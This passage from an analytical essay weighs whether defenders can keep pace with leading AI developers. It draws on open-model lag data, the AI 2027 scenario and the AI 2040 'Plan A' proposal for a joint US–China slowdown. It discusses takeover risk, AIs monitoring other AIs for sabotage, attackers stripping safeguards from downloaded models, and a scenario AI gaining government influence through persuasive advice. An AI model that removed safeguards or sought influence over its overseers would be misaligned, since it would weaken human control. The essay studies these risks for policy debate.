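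Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. His example is a fair warning against assuming that someone will build a defence just because AI makes it possible. But one example proves little, and people would presumably try harder if their lives depended on it.

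### How far behind the followers are

The gap between closed AI models and downloadable, open-weight ones gives some evidence of how quickly others catch up with the leading AI companies. Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind on the research group Epoch AI's general index of AI capability. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

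The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar gap in computer security. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, was the best open model yet when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive security tasks, but it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

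A gap of four to eight months seems to support Buterin's argument. A city or hospital could defend itself with a downloaded AI close to last year's best, and no company could switch it off. But attackers could download it too and easily remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

These studies also compare released models. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 for its own use and shows even America's allies only obsolete models. If a company keeps its best AI internal, we can't use the time between public releases to measure how far behind everyone else is.

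A lag of four months also means more when AI research speeds up. The table shows how much progress, measured at the ordinary human pace, fits into those four months:

| Speed of AI research | Progress in a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary human pace | 4 months |
| 5 times faster | 1 year 8 months |
| 10 times faster | 3 years 4 months |
| 25 times faster | 8 years 4 months |
| 50 times faster | 16 years 8 months |

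The follower may fall further behind than the four months the table assumes. In August 2027 of the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster. At those speeds, OpenBrain's lead grows by 15 months of ordinary progress every month. A follower can close some of the gap by copying, as open-model companies do when they train on a leading model's answers, but it can't do this without access to the model.

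How much those extra years help an attacker depends on what it can do with them. If Buterin is right that critical software can be made almost free of bugs, an attacker eight years ahead might find no more holes in it than one eight months ahead. A long lead is much more dangerous if the attacker can invent something the defender hasn't thought of, which is what worries Kokotajlo. A short lag today is therefore a reason to doubt that one company will come to dominate, but a weak one if research speeds up as much as *AI 2027* predicts.

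### A plan in which governments respond

In July 2026 the same group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments ensure that rivals catch up. The announcement calls its "Plan A" a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

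Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would and cheat if it benefits them. The American and Chinese governments agree to control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that if China hid the rest, it would need more than ten years to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

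The two countries then jointly let AI improve until the mid-2030s and pause when it reaches the level of the best humans. They use that AI to work out how to make a superintelligence trustworthy, while AIs from other companies and countries watch for sabotage.

In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gives four principles behind the plan. Governments should slow AI research down, make companies publish how they do it, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, they would agree to destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. He expects the slowdown and the publishing requirement to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

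Plan A would therefore give Buterin's defenders the time and independence they lack in *AI 2027*. It also resembles his advice. He wants wide access to AI and a treaty on the most advanced hardware, though he puts more faith in the defences.

The world changes a great deal during the pause. By 2032–33 the economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, partly so that no country falls too far behind. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. If they started out equal, America's would be nine times as large after ten years, and America could easily crush China.

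Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. In Axios' *First look*, he says it's still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

Plan A also makes some doubtful assumptions. A reader who commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that political leaders would have to accept the safety researchers' view of AI by about 2028, including the idea that any AI policy has to deal with China. The same reader asks why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given that it has the legal powers, the companies are unpopular, and the country has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. This is a good objection, because Plan A has governments inspect nearly every AI chip on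 Earth and cap the growth of whole economies, yet it leaves the companies that build the AI in private hands.

Political will is the other difficulty. Alexander says the authors partly rely on voters and politicians trusting AI forecasters enough to support far bolder policies than they would today. These forecasters might help, but they would need to be trustworthy before anyone had fully worked out how to make AI trustworthy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI also wins over the government by giving very good advice.

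Governments could also slow AI down for more ordinary reasons. A president who fears that AI companies will swing the next election, or a party leadership that fears for its control of the country, might restrict them without thinking about superintelligence. Neither would need to trust the other side or sign an agreement. But a country that slowed down alone would have to accept that its rival might not, and the safety staff in *AI 2027* lose to this argument. In November 2027 of the scenario, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause and most of the American public wants to negotiate, but the president refuses because his side is winning.
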